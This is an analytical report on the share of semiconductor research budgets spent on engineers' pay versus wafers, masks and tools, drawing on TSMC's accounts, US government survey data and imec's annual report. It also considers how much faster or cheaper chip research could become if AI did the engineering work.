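# How chip research budgets split between engineers and wafers, masks and tools

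## What chip research money buys

Semiconductor research and development covers the design of new computer chips and the methods for manufacturing them. The companies and governments that fund it pay mainly for the time of engineers, scientists and technicians, and for physical inputs, which are whatever the experiments use up or wear out. These include silicon wafers, chemicals, spare parts, cleanroom space and expensive machines. The labor share of a research budget is the fraction spent on pay, benefits and bonuses for the people doing the research. The split matters in practice because AI systems have begun to take over some of the engineers' work, but the experiments they plan still have to wait for a factory to run them.

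Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. A chip factory, or fab, builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size. The machine's optics shrink the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch material away, add new films or shoot ions into the silicon. According to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines, a fab repeats the printing 100 times or more to make one chip.

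Few companies do all of this work. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and own no fabs. Foundries, the largest being Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture chips that other companies design. ASML's *How microchips are made* classifies Intel and Samsung as companies that do both. Nvidia's research budget therefore pays for quite different things from TSMC's, though both count as chip research.

### One cycle of process research

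Process research develops ways to manufacture chips. Its largest projects are new "nodes", generations of manufacturing technology that companies sell under names such as 3nm and 2nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Winning The Global Race For Semiconductor Technology With Virtual Fabrication* says process research calls for "an entirely different set of engineers and skills" from chip design. These engineers build test wafers, which are not meant for sale, analyze them, adjust the process and repeat this many times.

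In a hypothetical but ordinary case, tests show that some transistors leak current, and the engineers suspect an etching step. They choose a few new settings for the etcher and try each one on a few test wafers in the next batch. They can reuse the old masks if only the settings change, but a change to the pattern requires new ones. *ZettaLith* (2025), a design proposal for an AI chip, puts the time from first data preparation to finished masks at two to three months for a leading-edge set.

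Much of that preparation is correction, because light distorts very small shapes on their way to the wafer. Engineers distort the mask in advance to cancel the effect. Their instructions, called a recipe, can run to tens of thousands of lines, because they add a rule whenever a simulation or a test chip reveals another badly printed spot. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to a language model. With ten runs of a commercial correction tool for each of 20 small pieces of layout, the model cut the average worst error in edge position from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometers on one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. This is skilled engineering work, and the model did it better than the seven other automated methods tested. But the layouts came from an open 45-nanometer design kit, far from the leading edge, and the tool simulated the printing instead of using real wafers.

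Process research uses wafers, which robots carry from machine to machine. The number of steps depends on the process and, presumably, on how the steps are counted. EMSNow gives up to 1,400 for a wafer, AppleInsider, citing the BBC, gives more than 3,000 at TSMC's plant in Arizona, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* gives about 5,000 for modern fabs. Along the way, inspection machines check line widths, film thickness and layer alignment. At the end, probes touch test structures and record whether the transistors switch and the memory cells hold their data.

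Then the engineers have to interpret the results, which can be hard when a chip only partly works. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up developing a 2nm process, has shown working transistors of the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. But it reportedly cannot yet combine them into working SRAM, the fast memory built into nearly every processor (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, November 21, 2026). Good transistors do not guarantee good memory cells, and Rapidus could learn whether its cells worked only by making some.

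*Semiconductor Process Development*, an article published in Semiconductor Engineering around 2017, estimates that each development cycle took two months to process the wafers and another month to characterize them, modify the process and submit new wafers. A fab typically went through 8 to 12 cycles before production, at $45 million to $50 million each, for a total of $360 million to $600 million over two or three years. These figures are old and may be high, because the article promotes simulation software as a substitute for some of the wafers. It doesn't divide the cost between wages and wafers, but its division of time is still useful because it separates the wait for the fab from the wait for the engineers. Chip History Center's *Faster learning cycles* similarly divides the cycle into time to question, time to answer and time to decision. Engineers control the first and last of these,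 while the fab controls most of the second.

### How long a wafer takes, and how many masks

A 2nm wafer typically spends about 120 days in the fab, according to a company presentation reported in van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). That is a little over 17 weeks, in the middle of the 14 to 20 weeks EMSNow gives for advanced processes. The average for all chips is about 12 weeks.

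Much of this time is waiting. Tom's Hardware explained that fabs move wafers in batches of 25, so when a machine handles one wafer at a time, the other 24 sit in a queue. Rapidus wants to process wafers singly at every step and promises 50 days for a normal run and 15 for an urgent one, but it has not started mass production. If the 15-day figure is even roughly right, chemistry and physics account for only a small part of the usual 120 days, and the rest comes from keeping expensive machines busy. A research manager can recover some of that time by letting test wafers jump the queue, but then machines stand idle or customers wait.

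Engineers can also run a "short loop", which includes only the part of the process they want to learn about. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes short loops as common two decades ago in the development of a chip's wiring layers. Rapidus had its first transistor results 12 days after it started its first batch, according to Converge Digest (2025). A run that short almost certainly left out most of the wiring. The problem with memory cells emerged later.

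A design on TSMC's 5nm process uses about 81 masks, by the count of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Aki Fujimura, who heads the mask-software company D2S, recalled in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that the number had passed 100 in some cases before fabs adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, around the 7nm generation. EUV light can print a layer in one exposure that otherwise takes two or three, each with its own mask, but EUV masks cost more and fabs use them up faster. Newer nodes also use more EUV masks. TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) relayed a Korean press report that Samsung's 3nm process has 20 EUV layers and that its 2nm process was to have a number in the high twenties. Those figures exclude the many layers that older machines print. A reasonable working figure for a full leading-edge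 set is about 80 to 100 masks.

### Design research and equipment research

Design research is the work on what circuit to put on a chip. Engineers describe the circuit in code, simulate it, check it against its specification and use software to lay out the transistors and wires. Nearly all of this happens on computers, so a failed attempt costs computing time and salaries. The physical costs come late and all at once, at tape-out, when the company releases the finished design for mask making and manufacture. The company then waits months for a prototype.

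AI tools have already shortened some of the work before tape-out. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites the design-software company Cadence's claim that one checking loop went from five weeks to less than a day. Wang also warns that such figures come from vendors and cover selected tasks, and no vendor has shown an equal cut in the schedule of a whole chip. Engineers still need prototypes to find flaws that careful checking misses. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang quotes, only 14% of custom-chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and the rest had flaws to deal with after paying for masks and wafers.

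Equipment research often requires experiments on complete machines. At ASML, a component that works well on its own can fail inside the full scanner. For example, a stronger light source gives off more heat, which shifts an optical part by a microscopic distance, and the layers of the chip no longer line up. Silicon Canals gives this as the reason ASML assembles and tests whole modules together at its headquarters in Veldhoven. ASML's customers also run experiments. SemiAnalysis reported that Intel has compared a single exposure on ASML's newest type of scanner, known as High-NA, with an existing sequence of three exposures and more than 40 process steps. For this comparison Intel needed both test wafers and the scanner, which had a projected price of $350 million.

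### How a budget records the spending

Accountants sort this spending into a few categories, including pay, consumables, machine repairs and outside services. Consumables are materials that a lab uses up within the year. This category usually combines wafers with chemicals, gases and small parts, so outsiders can seldom tell how much was spent on wafers alone. Outside services are jobs done under contract by other organizations, such as making a mask set or running an experiment at a research institute. Part of that money pays the contractors' engineers, but the buyer's accounts do not record it as pay.

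Companies normally expense these items, charging the full amount as a cost in the year it arises. They capitalize tools and buildings, recording the purchase as an asset and charging part of the price as depreciation in each year of its expected life. The purchase itself appears among the cash flows. TSMC (2025), for example, separately reported capital expenditures of $9.6 billion for the second quarter of 2025. That sum covers the whole company, and most of it presumably went into production, but companies account for research tools in the same way.

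A hypothetical lab spends $50 million a year on staff and $30 million a year on consumables, repairs and outside services. In its first year it also buys a $100 million etching tool, which it expects to last five years, so it records a cost of $20 million a year for the tool.

| Year | Cash spent | Labor share of cash | Cost charged | Labor share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 million | 28% | $100 million | 50% |
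| 2 to 5, each | $80 million | 63% | $100 million | 50% |
| 6 onward | $80 million | 63% | $80 million | 63% |

The same people use the same machine every year, yet the labor share is 28%, 50% or 63% depending on the year and the method. Over the first five years combined, both methods give 50%. In a lab that keeps growing, the results differ permanently because each year's purchases exceed that year's depreciation, so labor's share is higher when equipment is counted by depreciation than when it is counted in cash.

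Research wafers often run on tools that also make chips for sale, so the company has to decide how much of each tool's cost to count as research. No research budget includes the revenue a fab gives up while its tools process test wafers.

### What would happen if the engineers cost almost nothing

How much faster or cheaper would chip research become if AI did the engineers' work at little cost? Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI might speed up its own development, considers a case in which AI systems take over all the cognitive research work at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, design better chips, and then run on those chips. The essay also acknowledges that hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world.

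Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is the rule that speeding up one part of a job saves at most the time that part took. If a dinner takes twenty minutes to chop and forty minutes to bake, chopping instantly would still leave forty minutes of baking.

In process research, faster engineers don't shorten the wafer run. On the 2017 figures, a three-month cycle would still take at least two months if the engineers needed no time at all, and somewhat longer in practice because measuring the wafers takes up part of the third month. Wang works through a similar case for a custom chip, using invented shares of the schedule: half for writing and checking the design, a fifth for physical design checks, and the remaining 30% for fabrication and testing the finished chips. In his most optimistic scenario, the writing goes eight times faster and the checking four times, with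 smaller gains everywhere else, and the whole project goes only twice as fast.

The same reasoning applies to money, with different numbers. If engineers were free, the hypothetical lab's yearly cost would halve, regardless of the effect on the schedule. The lab could then spend the savings on more test wafers and run more experiments in parallel, which would bring answers sooner even if each wafer took just as long to process. The law also holds the number of experiments fixed, but better engineers might need fewer.

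## What company accounts show: TSMC and other chip manufacturers

TSMC itemizes its research spending once a year, in the accounts of its parent company. In 2025 it spent NT$237.0 billion on research, about $7.5 billion at the year-end exchange rate. Payroll came to NT$98.1 billion, or 41%. Consumables made up 25%, depreciation 15%, repair and maintenance 6%, and costs the company labels only "others" 12%.

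The payroll figure includes bonuses and benefits. TSMC reports payroll separately for research, administration and sales, and the three figures add up exactly to those departments' labor cost in another schedule, which covers salaries, bonuses, insurance and pensions.

TSMC spends most of its research budget on manufacturing processes, since it sells no chips of its own design. According to its annual report, the 2025 work included the 2nm process, which entered volume production that year, and its successors, A16 and A14. The company also worked on ways to stack and package chips, and on specialized processes for cars, sensors and displays.

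### Research spending since 2017

In 2017 TSMC spent 34% of a much smaller research budget on payroll. Research payroll was NT$28.6 billion in both 2018 and 2019, but its share of the budget fell to 32% in 2019 because other research costs kept growing. The share returned to 34% in 2020 and 2021 and has fluctuated much more since then. The table gives amounts in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

| Year | Total | Payroll | Consumables | Depreciation | Repairs | Other | Payroll share |
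|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79.9 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 3.4 | 11.5 | 34% |
| 2018 | 84.9 | 28.6 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 2019 | 90.5 | 28.6 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 32% |
| 2020 | 108.6 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 34% |
| 2021 | 123.4 | 42.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 34% |
| 2022 | 160.8 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 26.0 | 6.6 | 17.4 | 38% |
| 2023 | 178.7 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 26.9 | 8.7 | 21.5 | 32% |
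| 2024 | 198.4 | about 75 | – | – | – | – | about 38% |
| 2025 | 237.0 | 98.1 | 60.1 | 36.5 | 13.4 | 28.9 | 41% |

The 2024 research payroll is an estimate. The research, administration and sales departments had a combined labor cost of NT$102.8 billion that year. Research accounted for 72% to 75% of the three departments' labor cost in each year from 2020 to 2023 and in 2025. If its share was in the same range in 2024, the research payroll was NT$74 billion to NT$77 billion, or 37% to 39% of research spending.

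Payroll made up about 36% of the total over the nine years. In 2023, TSMC spent more on consumables than on its research staff.

### Why the payroll share rose

TSMC's research payroll grew by 72% between 2023 and 2025, mostly because of higher pay per employee. The parent company's average headcount grew by 16% over that period, to 76,916, while its average labor cost per employee grew by 47%, to NT$4.4 million, or about $141,000. All other research costs grew by only 14%, slightly less than the workforce. If labor cost per employee had stayed at its 2023 level, payroll would have been about 32% of the research budget in 2025, the same share as in 2023.

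This calculation uses averages for the whole parent company because the accounts don't give the number of research staff or their average pay. The averages are probably close enough, because research payroll was between 28% and 30% of the company's total labor cost in every year from 2020 to 2023, and again in 2025. Average pay for research staff can't have changed very differently from everyone else's unless a change in the number of research staff offset the difference.

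The starting year matters somewhat, because bonuses were poor in 2023, when average salary and bonus fell by 13.8%. But comparing 2025 with 2024 gives much the same result. Average salary and bonus rose by 22.95% in 2025, while the average number of staff rose by about 10%. If labor costs per employee had stayed at their 2024 level, payroll would have been about 37% of research spending in 2025, slightly below the 2024 estimate.

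Depreciation helps to explain why payroll's share of the research budget was higher in 2025 than in 2019, but not why it jumped after 2023. From 2019 to 2025 research depreciation grew by 58%, while consumables, repairs and other costs together grew by 164%. Had depreciation kept pace with them, payroll's share in 2025 would have been between 37% and 38%. Nearly all of this gap opened before 2023, as depreciation fell from 26% of the budget to 15%. But consumables rose from 25% to 36% over the same years, so payroll's share ended where it began. After 2023 depreciation grew slightly faster than the research budget.

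TSMC doesn't explain why research depreciation rose so slowly. One possible reason is that tools often stay in use after a company has written off their full price, as in the sixth year of the hypothetical lab. TSMC may also now do more of its research on tools that it counts as production equipment.

TSMC's research spending on consumables nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 7% over the next two years, even though the research budget grew by a third. The timing of the fall fits the end of 2nm development. Wafers made before a process enters production can't be sold, so their cost probably counts as research. Once production starts, similar wafers become inventory. But TSMC was also developing A16 and A14 in 2025, so this can only be part of the explanation.

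### Bonuses and the engineers' contribution

TSMC pays its staff a monthly salary and two main bonuses: a quarterly one based on that quarter's results, and an annual one, called profit sharing, based on the year's profit. Both bonuses can change quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, when the company posted record earnings, it raised bonuses by more than 50% from a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q2 employee bonuses rise more than 50% year-on-year* (2026).

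TSMC's board approved NT$206.1 billion in bonuses for 2025, half paid quarterly and half as profit sharing. That was about 61% of the parent company's labor cost. Focus Taiwan reported bonuses of NT$140.5 billion for 2024, or 55% of that year's labor cost. In both years bonuses equaled 12.0% of the parent company's net income. If quarterly payments and profit sharing were also equal in 2023, the unpaid profit sharing on TSMC's balance sheet implies total bonuses of about NT$100 billion that year, or half of labor cost.

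If research staff had the same mix of salary and bonus as other employees, bonuses made up about NT$59 billion of the research budget in 2025. The remaining NT$39 billion of payroll was 22% of research spending excluding bonuses, up from 19% in 2023 by the same calculation. The labor share therefore rose by about three percentage points between 2023 and 2025 when bonuses are excluded, compared with nine when they are included.

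Payroll's share of TSMC's research spending is likely to rise again in 2026. If full-year bonuses increase by half and all other research costs stay at their 2025 level, the share will reach about 48% without any change in the research itself.

The payroll share is therefore a poor measure of how much engineers contribute. Between 2022 and 2023 TSMC's average staff grew by 7%, but payroll fell from 38% of the research budget to 32%, partly because bonuses shrank and partly because spending on consumables grew by 30%. Engineers didn't become less important to the research that year, or much more important over the next two, when demand for AI chips lifted the company's profits. From 2023 to 2025 research payroll grew almost as fast as revenue, which rose by 76%, while other research spending barely rose by comparison.

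It is still reasonable to count the bonuses. TSMC considers industry practice when it sets them and aims to pay more than the industry average, and many engineers would presumably leave without them. The 41% figure is therefore the right one for what research staff cost in 2025. For the long-run balance between engineers and experiments, a figure in the mid-thirties percent is safer because it depends less on one very profitable year.

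The savings from automation would also depend on the bonus rules. If AI had done all the engineers' work in 2025 at almost no cost and TSMC had cut the bonus pool to match, the company would have saved 41% of its research budget. If the board had instead kept the pool at about 12% of net income and divided it among the remaining employees, TSMC would have saved only the engineers' salaries and benefits, about 16% of the budget. Competition for staff would probably push the savings to between these two figures.

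### What the consumables line contains

Most of the spending on test wafers should fall under consumables, though TSMC gives no separate figure for it. This category seems to include more than raw materials, because research consumables cost NT$64.6 billion in 2023, while the raw materials for all of TSMC's production cost NT$47.0 billion. The two amounts aren't fully comparable, because factories also use supplies that TSMC records under manufacturing expenses. Even so, its researchers are very unlikely to have used more blank silicon than its fabs, which shipped the equivalent of 12 million 300-millimeter wafers that year.

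A likelier explanation is that the research budget pays for wafers that the fabs have already partly processed. Each year TSMC takes some unfinished wafers out of inventory and records their cost under manufacturing or operating expenses. These transfers rose from NT$38.0 billion in 2021 to NT$81.9 billion in 2023, then fell to NT$65.4 billion in 2025. In the same years, spending on research consumables rose from NT$36.3 billion to NT$64.6 billion, then fell to NT$60.1 billion. Three years are not much evidence, and TSMC doesn't disclose how much of the transferred amount went to research.

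If the explanation is right, consumables include some pay and depreciation, because the book value of an unfinished wafer includes the cost of the technicians who worked on it and the machines it passed through. In 2025 labor made up about 14% of TSMC's manufacturing cost and depreciation about 40%. If all research consumables had the same composition, the labor share of research would be 45% instead of 41%, and depreciation would be 26% instead of 15%. This assumption is extreme because some consumables must be ordinary chemicals and parts. The additional labor would also be mostly factory work, which an AI system that plans experiments and interprets results would not replace.

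Shared tools create a similar problem. In 2025 research accounted for 29% of the parent company's labor cost but only 6% of its depreciation. TSMC does some of its research centrally and some in individual fabs, where engineers mainly improve manufacturing processes. Much of the fab work presumably uses production tools. The research budget may cover part of the cost of these tools through the wafers it takes from inventory, or none of it. Either way, 15% probably understates tools' share of TSMC's research cost.

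Mask costs are even harder to find in the accounts. TSMC makes its own masks, so a set for a research project may never appear as a purchase. The cost of a set consists of the mask makers' pay, the blank plates and the wear on the machines that write the patterns. TSMC doesn't disclose which of these costs it counts as research or where it records them.

### How much the other gaps matter

The parent company's accounts leave out research at subsidiaries. Including it raises TSMC's 2025 research spending by only 4%, to NT$246.4 billion. The labor share would be 44% if that extra spending were all payroll and 40% if none of it were.

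The "others" line could matter more. No single item in it exceeds 5% of the research total, so the NT$28.9 billion must include at least three costs. These might be electricity, software licenses and fees to outside research organizations such as imec in Belgium. Even if the whole amount paid for outside engineers, the labor share would be 54%.

Counting cash spending instead of depreciation lowers the labor share. In 2025 TSMC's parent company spent NT$1,046 billion on property, plant and equipment, 1.7 times its depreciation for the year. If its spending on research tools exceeded their depreciation by the same ratio, the labor share would fall from 41% to about 37%. In 2024, equipment purchases were only 3% higher than depreciation.

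### Intel, Micron and new disclosure rules

Labor's share of TSMC's research budget is probably low for a large chip manufacturer. Intel and Samsung research chip design as well as manufacturing, so they should spend more on pay for each dollar of physical inputs, unless their process research uses far more wafers than TSMC's. SK hynix and Micron also design the memory chips they make, but these chips repeat the same small circuit billions of times and probably need less design work than processors.

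Intel and Micron report research and development as a single line on their income statements, without a split like TSMC's. According to Micron's annual reports, its research expenses vary mainly with the number of development wafers it processes, the cost of advanced equipment for new products and processes, and personnel. Micron counts wafers as research until the new product has passed its internal tests, so a delay in those tests can raise research spending even if engineers do no extra work.

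US public companies will soon have to report how much of each main expense line on the income statement, including research, consists of employee compensation, depreciation, amortization and purchases of inventory. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, introduced the requirement in November 2024 in a standard called ASU 2024-03. It applies to annual reports for fiscal years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later.

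Intel's first fiscal year under the rule starts at the end of December 2026, so its first figures should appear in early 2028. Micron's fiscal year starts around the beginning of September, so it can wait until its fiscal 2028 report, due in autumn 2028. The new figures will show labor's share of research spending at both companies, but they won't necessarily show the cost of test wafers or masks, because companies may leave such costs in a remainder that they describe only in words.

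The American figures will have a problem similar to the one with bonuses, because employee compensation includes shares. US companies generally value these shares at the market price on the day they grant them, so when a company's share price rises, granting the same number of shares adds more to its research costs.

Companies that use international accounting standards, including TSMC, face a similar change. A new standard, IFRS 18, takes effect in 2027, although TSMC notes that Taiwan will not require it until 2028. Under the standard, companies that group expenses by function must disclose how much employee benefits and depreciation each function includes. This adds little to what TSMC already publishes, but it should make comparisons with other manufacturers easier.

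## What government surveys show

Chip manufacturers in the United States spent 64% of their 2022 research budgets on labor, compared with 38% at TSMC that year. The US figure comes from an annual survey by the National Science Foundation and the Census Bureau. The foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics published the breakdown by type of cost in *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components did $49.3 billion of research in the US, and $31.4 billion of that was labor. Companies that make chip-manufacturing machines did another $5.4 billion, 57% of it labor.

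Labor's share of research cost was slightly higher in 2021 than in 2022. Moris and Rhodes (2024), in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries*, put the 2021 share at 66% for chipmakers ($31.1 billion of $47.4 billion) and 58% for machinery makers ($3.1 billion of $5.3 billion), compared with an average of 63% for all manufacturing. Labor's share fell at chipmakers in 2022 because their labor costs rose by less than 1% while their other research costs rose by 10%.

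The table gives each type of cost as a rounded percentage of 2022 research spending. It includes software publishers for comparison because their research needs few physical inputs.

| Type of cost | Chipmakers | Chip machinery makers | All manufacturing | Software publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 52 | 50 | 51 | 59 |
| Stock awards | 10 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Temporary staff | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
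| **All labor** | **64** | **57** | **61** | **80** |
| Materials and supplies | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Depreciation | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Leases and small equipment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Licenses, services and other | 20 | 22 | 23 | 14 |

Only about 16% of chipmakers' research spending clearly went on physical inputs (materials, depreciation, leases and small equipment). This figure is slightly too high because depreciation here includes the falling value of purchased patents and other intangible assets. The largest cost after pay is "other", which the survey doesn't break down, at $9.1 billion or 19% of the total. It could include electricity and design software, and perhaps the prototype wafers that design companies buy from foundries. The physical share could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to 35%.

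### Who answers the survey and what they report

For the 2023 survey, the Census Bureau sampled 46,000 companies to represent about 1.2 million. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, about 21,000 of them were known to do research, and the bureau always includes the companies that do the most research. It leaves out companies with fewer than 10 US employees and those that spend less than $50,000 a year on research. The law requires companies to answer, but only 67% of those within the survey's scope gave a complete response for 2022, and 71% for 2023. The bureau estimates the missing data.

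The survey places each company in a single industry, normally the one in which it does most of its US research. Apple and Google design chips, but their chip research presumably appears under other industries. The chipmakers' group also includes companies that make capacitors, connectors and bare circuit boards. Moris and Rhodes, who mention both problems, counted about 660 companies with research spending in the chipmakers' group in 2021 and about 60 in the machinery group.

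The survey divides labor costs into three parts: pay and benefits, stock awards, and temporary staff, including contractors who work on site. The cost figures cover only research that a company does itself in the United States. They exclude payments to outside laboratories for running experiments and the cost of the company's engineers in other countries, such as India or Israel.

The 2023 results are not fully comparable with earlier ones, because some companies stopped reporting expenses that didn't meet the survey's definition of research. This doesn't seem to have changed labor's share of research spending much. Across all industries, it was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, as calculated from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

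### Adding the purchase of tools

Research spending in the survey includes depreciation but not the purchase of new tools and buildings, which companies report separately. In 2021 chipmakers spent $5.0 billion on such assets for research, and machinery makers spent $314 million. Adding these amounts to the research totals lowers the labor share from 66% to 59% for chipmakers and from 58% to 54% for machinery makers.

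But this sum counts some tools twice, once at purchase and again through depreciation. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics avoids this by subtracting depreciation before it adds capital spending. For chipmakers in 2022, that meant subtracting $2.8 billion and adding $5.0 billion, which raised the total to $51.6 billion and lowered the labor share from 64% to 61%. For machinery makers, the share fell from 57% to 55%. If depreciation was the same share of chipmakers' spending in 2021 as in 2022, the 59% figure for 2021 is about three percentage points too low.

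The center makes this adjustment to make its totals comparable with those of other countries, so 61% is the better figure for international comparisons. It is also less certain than the 64%, because more than half of the 2022 estimate of chipmakers' capital spending comes from adjustments for companies that didn't answer.

Not all of the capital spending buys physical inputs either. Machinery and equipment made up 64% of it for chipmakers in 2021, and software another 15%. A larger uncertainty is how companies account for tools used for both research and production. Chipmakers assigned 16% of their US capital spending to research that year, although 34% of their employees worked in research. TSMC's accounts have a similar imbalance, and the reported cost of research tools is probably too low in both cases.

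### Why the US share is higher than TSMC's

The difference between 64% and 38% is too large to result from how tools are counted. It more likely arises because US companies do more design research and pay their engineers more.

Design research probably makes up most of the US total. American companies accounted for about 62% of the world's spending on chip research in 2023, and Intel alone for 16%, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights reported by DIGITIMES (2024). Intel's spending was therefore about a quarter of the American total, and some of it went to chip design. Micron and several others also develop manufacturing processes, but Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD do not. The location of the work also suggests that design has the larger share. In 2021, about half of the research that chipmakers funded themselves took place in California, where Nvidia, Qualcomm and AMD have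 their headquarters. Oregon and Idaho, where Intel and Micron develop their processes, together had 18%.

If process research was a quarter of the US total in 2022 and had the same labor share as TSMC's research, all other research would need a labor share of 72% to bring the average up to 64%. This is quite plausible, since it is well below the 80% for software publishers. Research that chipmakers do for outside funders, which came to $3.4 billion in 2023, also provides some direct evidence. Labor made up 81% of that spending and materials only 2%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. Foreign companies provided about nine-tenths of this outside money in 2021, so much of the work was probably design that US offices did for a parent company abroad.

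Pay could explain nearly as much. In 2021, US chipmakers spent about $340,000 on pay, benefits and stock per full-time-equivalent research worker, compared with an average of about $206,000 across all US manufacturers. Part of this difference reflects higher pay throughout the chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found that average chip industry salaries were more than 30% above the national averages for related jobs.

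TSMC's average labor cost per employee was about $100,000 in 2023. If US chipmakers had spent that much per research employee in 2021, with no other change, labor would have been 37% of their research spending instead of 66%. But TSMC's average includes factory workers, and its researchers presumably earn more. At $150,000 per research employee, the US labor share would have been 46%.

If TSMC's researchers cost $150,000 each in 2022, paying them $340,000 instead would have raised labor to 58% of the company's research budget, with the same people, wafers and tools. A low labor share can therefore reflect low pay as much as expensive experiments.

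The survey doesn't show how much of the gap is due to pay and how much to the mix of work, since either could account for most of it. Pay probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because higher salaries wouldn't change how non-labor costs are divided. Materials made up 26% of US chipmakers' non-labor research costs in 2022, while consumables made up 50% of TSMC's. Bookkeeping could explain part of this difference if US companies record many of their wafers under "other", but a difference this large probably also means that TSMC runs more experiments for each dollar it spends on software, licenses and services.

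Stock awards matter much less. They were 15% of US chipmakers' research labor cost in 2022 and 16% in 2021, when the average for all manufacturing was 9%. Leaving them out lowers the 2022 labor share only from 64% to 60%. A fair comparison with TSMC would then also have to leave out its bonuses, which are a larger part of its payroll.

### Researchers and technicians

AI that runs on a computer can take over simulation or test planning more easily than vacuum pump repair. The survey divides research staff into researchers (including scientists, engineers and their managers), technicians and support staff, but it doesn't record how they spend their time.

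At chipmakers, 86% of the 93,000 research employees in 2021 were researchers, 11% were technicians and 4% were support staff, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. At machinery makers, 57% were researchers and 43% were technicians. The true share of technicians there could be several points higher or lower, because the published counts are rounded to the nearest thousand (6,000 technicians among 14,000 research employees). A high share makes sense because machinery makers have to build and run complete machines to test their ideas. Their researchers are also more likely to have doctorates, at 25% compared with 11% at chipmakers.

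Technicians' pay isn't listed separately. If technicians cost as much as other research staff, they took up about 7% of chipmakers' research spending in 2022, assuming the staff mix was the same as in 2021. If they cost half as much, they took up 4%. Labor other than technicians therefore took up 57% to 60% of the budget.

By the same calculation, technicians would account for 16% to 25% of machinery makers' research spending, much more than at chipmakers, leaving 33% to 41% for everyone else. Machinery makers' labor share is only seven points below chipmakers', but the share of spending that software could take over may be at least 20 points lower.

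These figures are upper limits for desk work, because many researchers also do hands-on work. A process engineer may spend the morning analyzing data from the last batch of wafers and the afternoon readjusting an etcher. If chipmakers' researchers and support staff spent a fifth of their paid time on hands-on work, desk work would be 46% to 48% of the research budget. The fifth is only an illustration, and the real fraction is probably lower at a design company and higher in a fab.

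## Research consortia and pilot lines

Imec, a nonprofit research center in Leuven, Belgium, spent 38% of its 2025 budget on pay, close to TSMC's 41% and far below US chipmakers' 64%. Imec develops new chip technology with the companies that will use it, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and competitors work side by side in its cleanrooms. Because it does little besides research, it doesn't have to divide the cost of tools between research and production, as TSMC does.

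The amounts below, in millions of euros, come from imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025*, which also gives the changes from 2024.

| Type of cost | 2024 | Share | 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 379.5 | 38% | 426.1 | 38% |
| Services and other goods | 274.0 | 28% | 319.0 | 28% |
| Materials and consumables | 235.0 | 24% | 257.8 | 23% |
| Depreciation, provisions and other | 104.5 | 11% | 117.8 | 11% |
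| **Total** | **993.0** | | **1,120.7** | |

Depreciation, write-offs and provisions made up €106.6 million of the last category in 2025, or 10% of all costs. Services include machine maintenance and some computing costs, so part of the spending on services also pays for physical inputs. Spending on materials rose by 10%, mainly because imec's cleanroom processed more wafers.

Labor's share hardly changed, although total spending grew by 13%. The number of employees rose by 12%, from 3,174 to 3,564, and labor costs rose by the same percentage. The average cost per employee therefore stayed at about €120,000, without the large swings that bonuses cause at TSMC.

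Low pay could explain nearly all of the difference between imec and US chipmakers. If imec's employees had cost $340,000 each, the US chipmakers' average for research staff in 2021, pay would have taken up about 60% of its budget.

### Counting purchases instead of depreciation

Imec spent €272.8 million on new assets in 2025, more than two and a half times its depreciation. Counting these purchases instead of depreciation lowers the labor share to 33%.

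Imec's report also contains a lower figure, €178.3 million invested in property, plant and equipment, which would make the labor share 36%. The higher figure fits the balance sheet better, because the book value of these assets rose by €162.2 million even after €105.4 million of depreciation. Imec must therefore have added about €268 million.

Purchases were unusually high in 2025 because imec was expanding. In two earlier years, apparently 2022 and 2023, imec spent €76.7 million and €134.8 million on assets, an average of about €106 million, which is close to the current annual depreciation. The 38% figure is therefore a better guide to an ordinary year, and 33% to a year of heavy investment.

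Depreciation will soon rise too. At the end of 2025, imec had €182 million of research equipment not yet in service. If it writes this off over five years, the extra €36 million a year will lower the labor share to 37%, assuming nothing else changes.

### What governments and partners contribute

Public funding came to €317 million in 2025, about 26% of imec's operating income. Most of it doesn't affect the split between labor and other costs, because imec records a cost the same way whether a grant or a customer pays for it. Grants for equipment don't reduce recorded depreciation either, since imec reports them separately as financial income.

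Belgium lets imec keep some of the income tax it withholds from its scientific staff, which was worth €37.1 million in 2025. Imec records this tax relief as income. Subtracting it from pay instead would lower the labor share slightly, to 36%.

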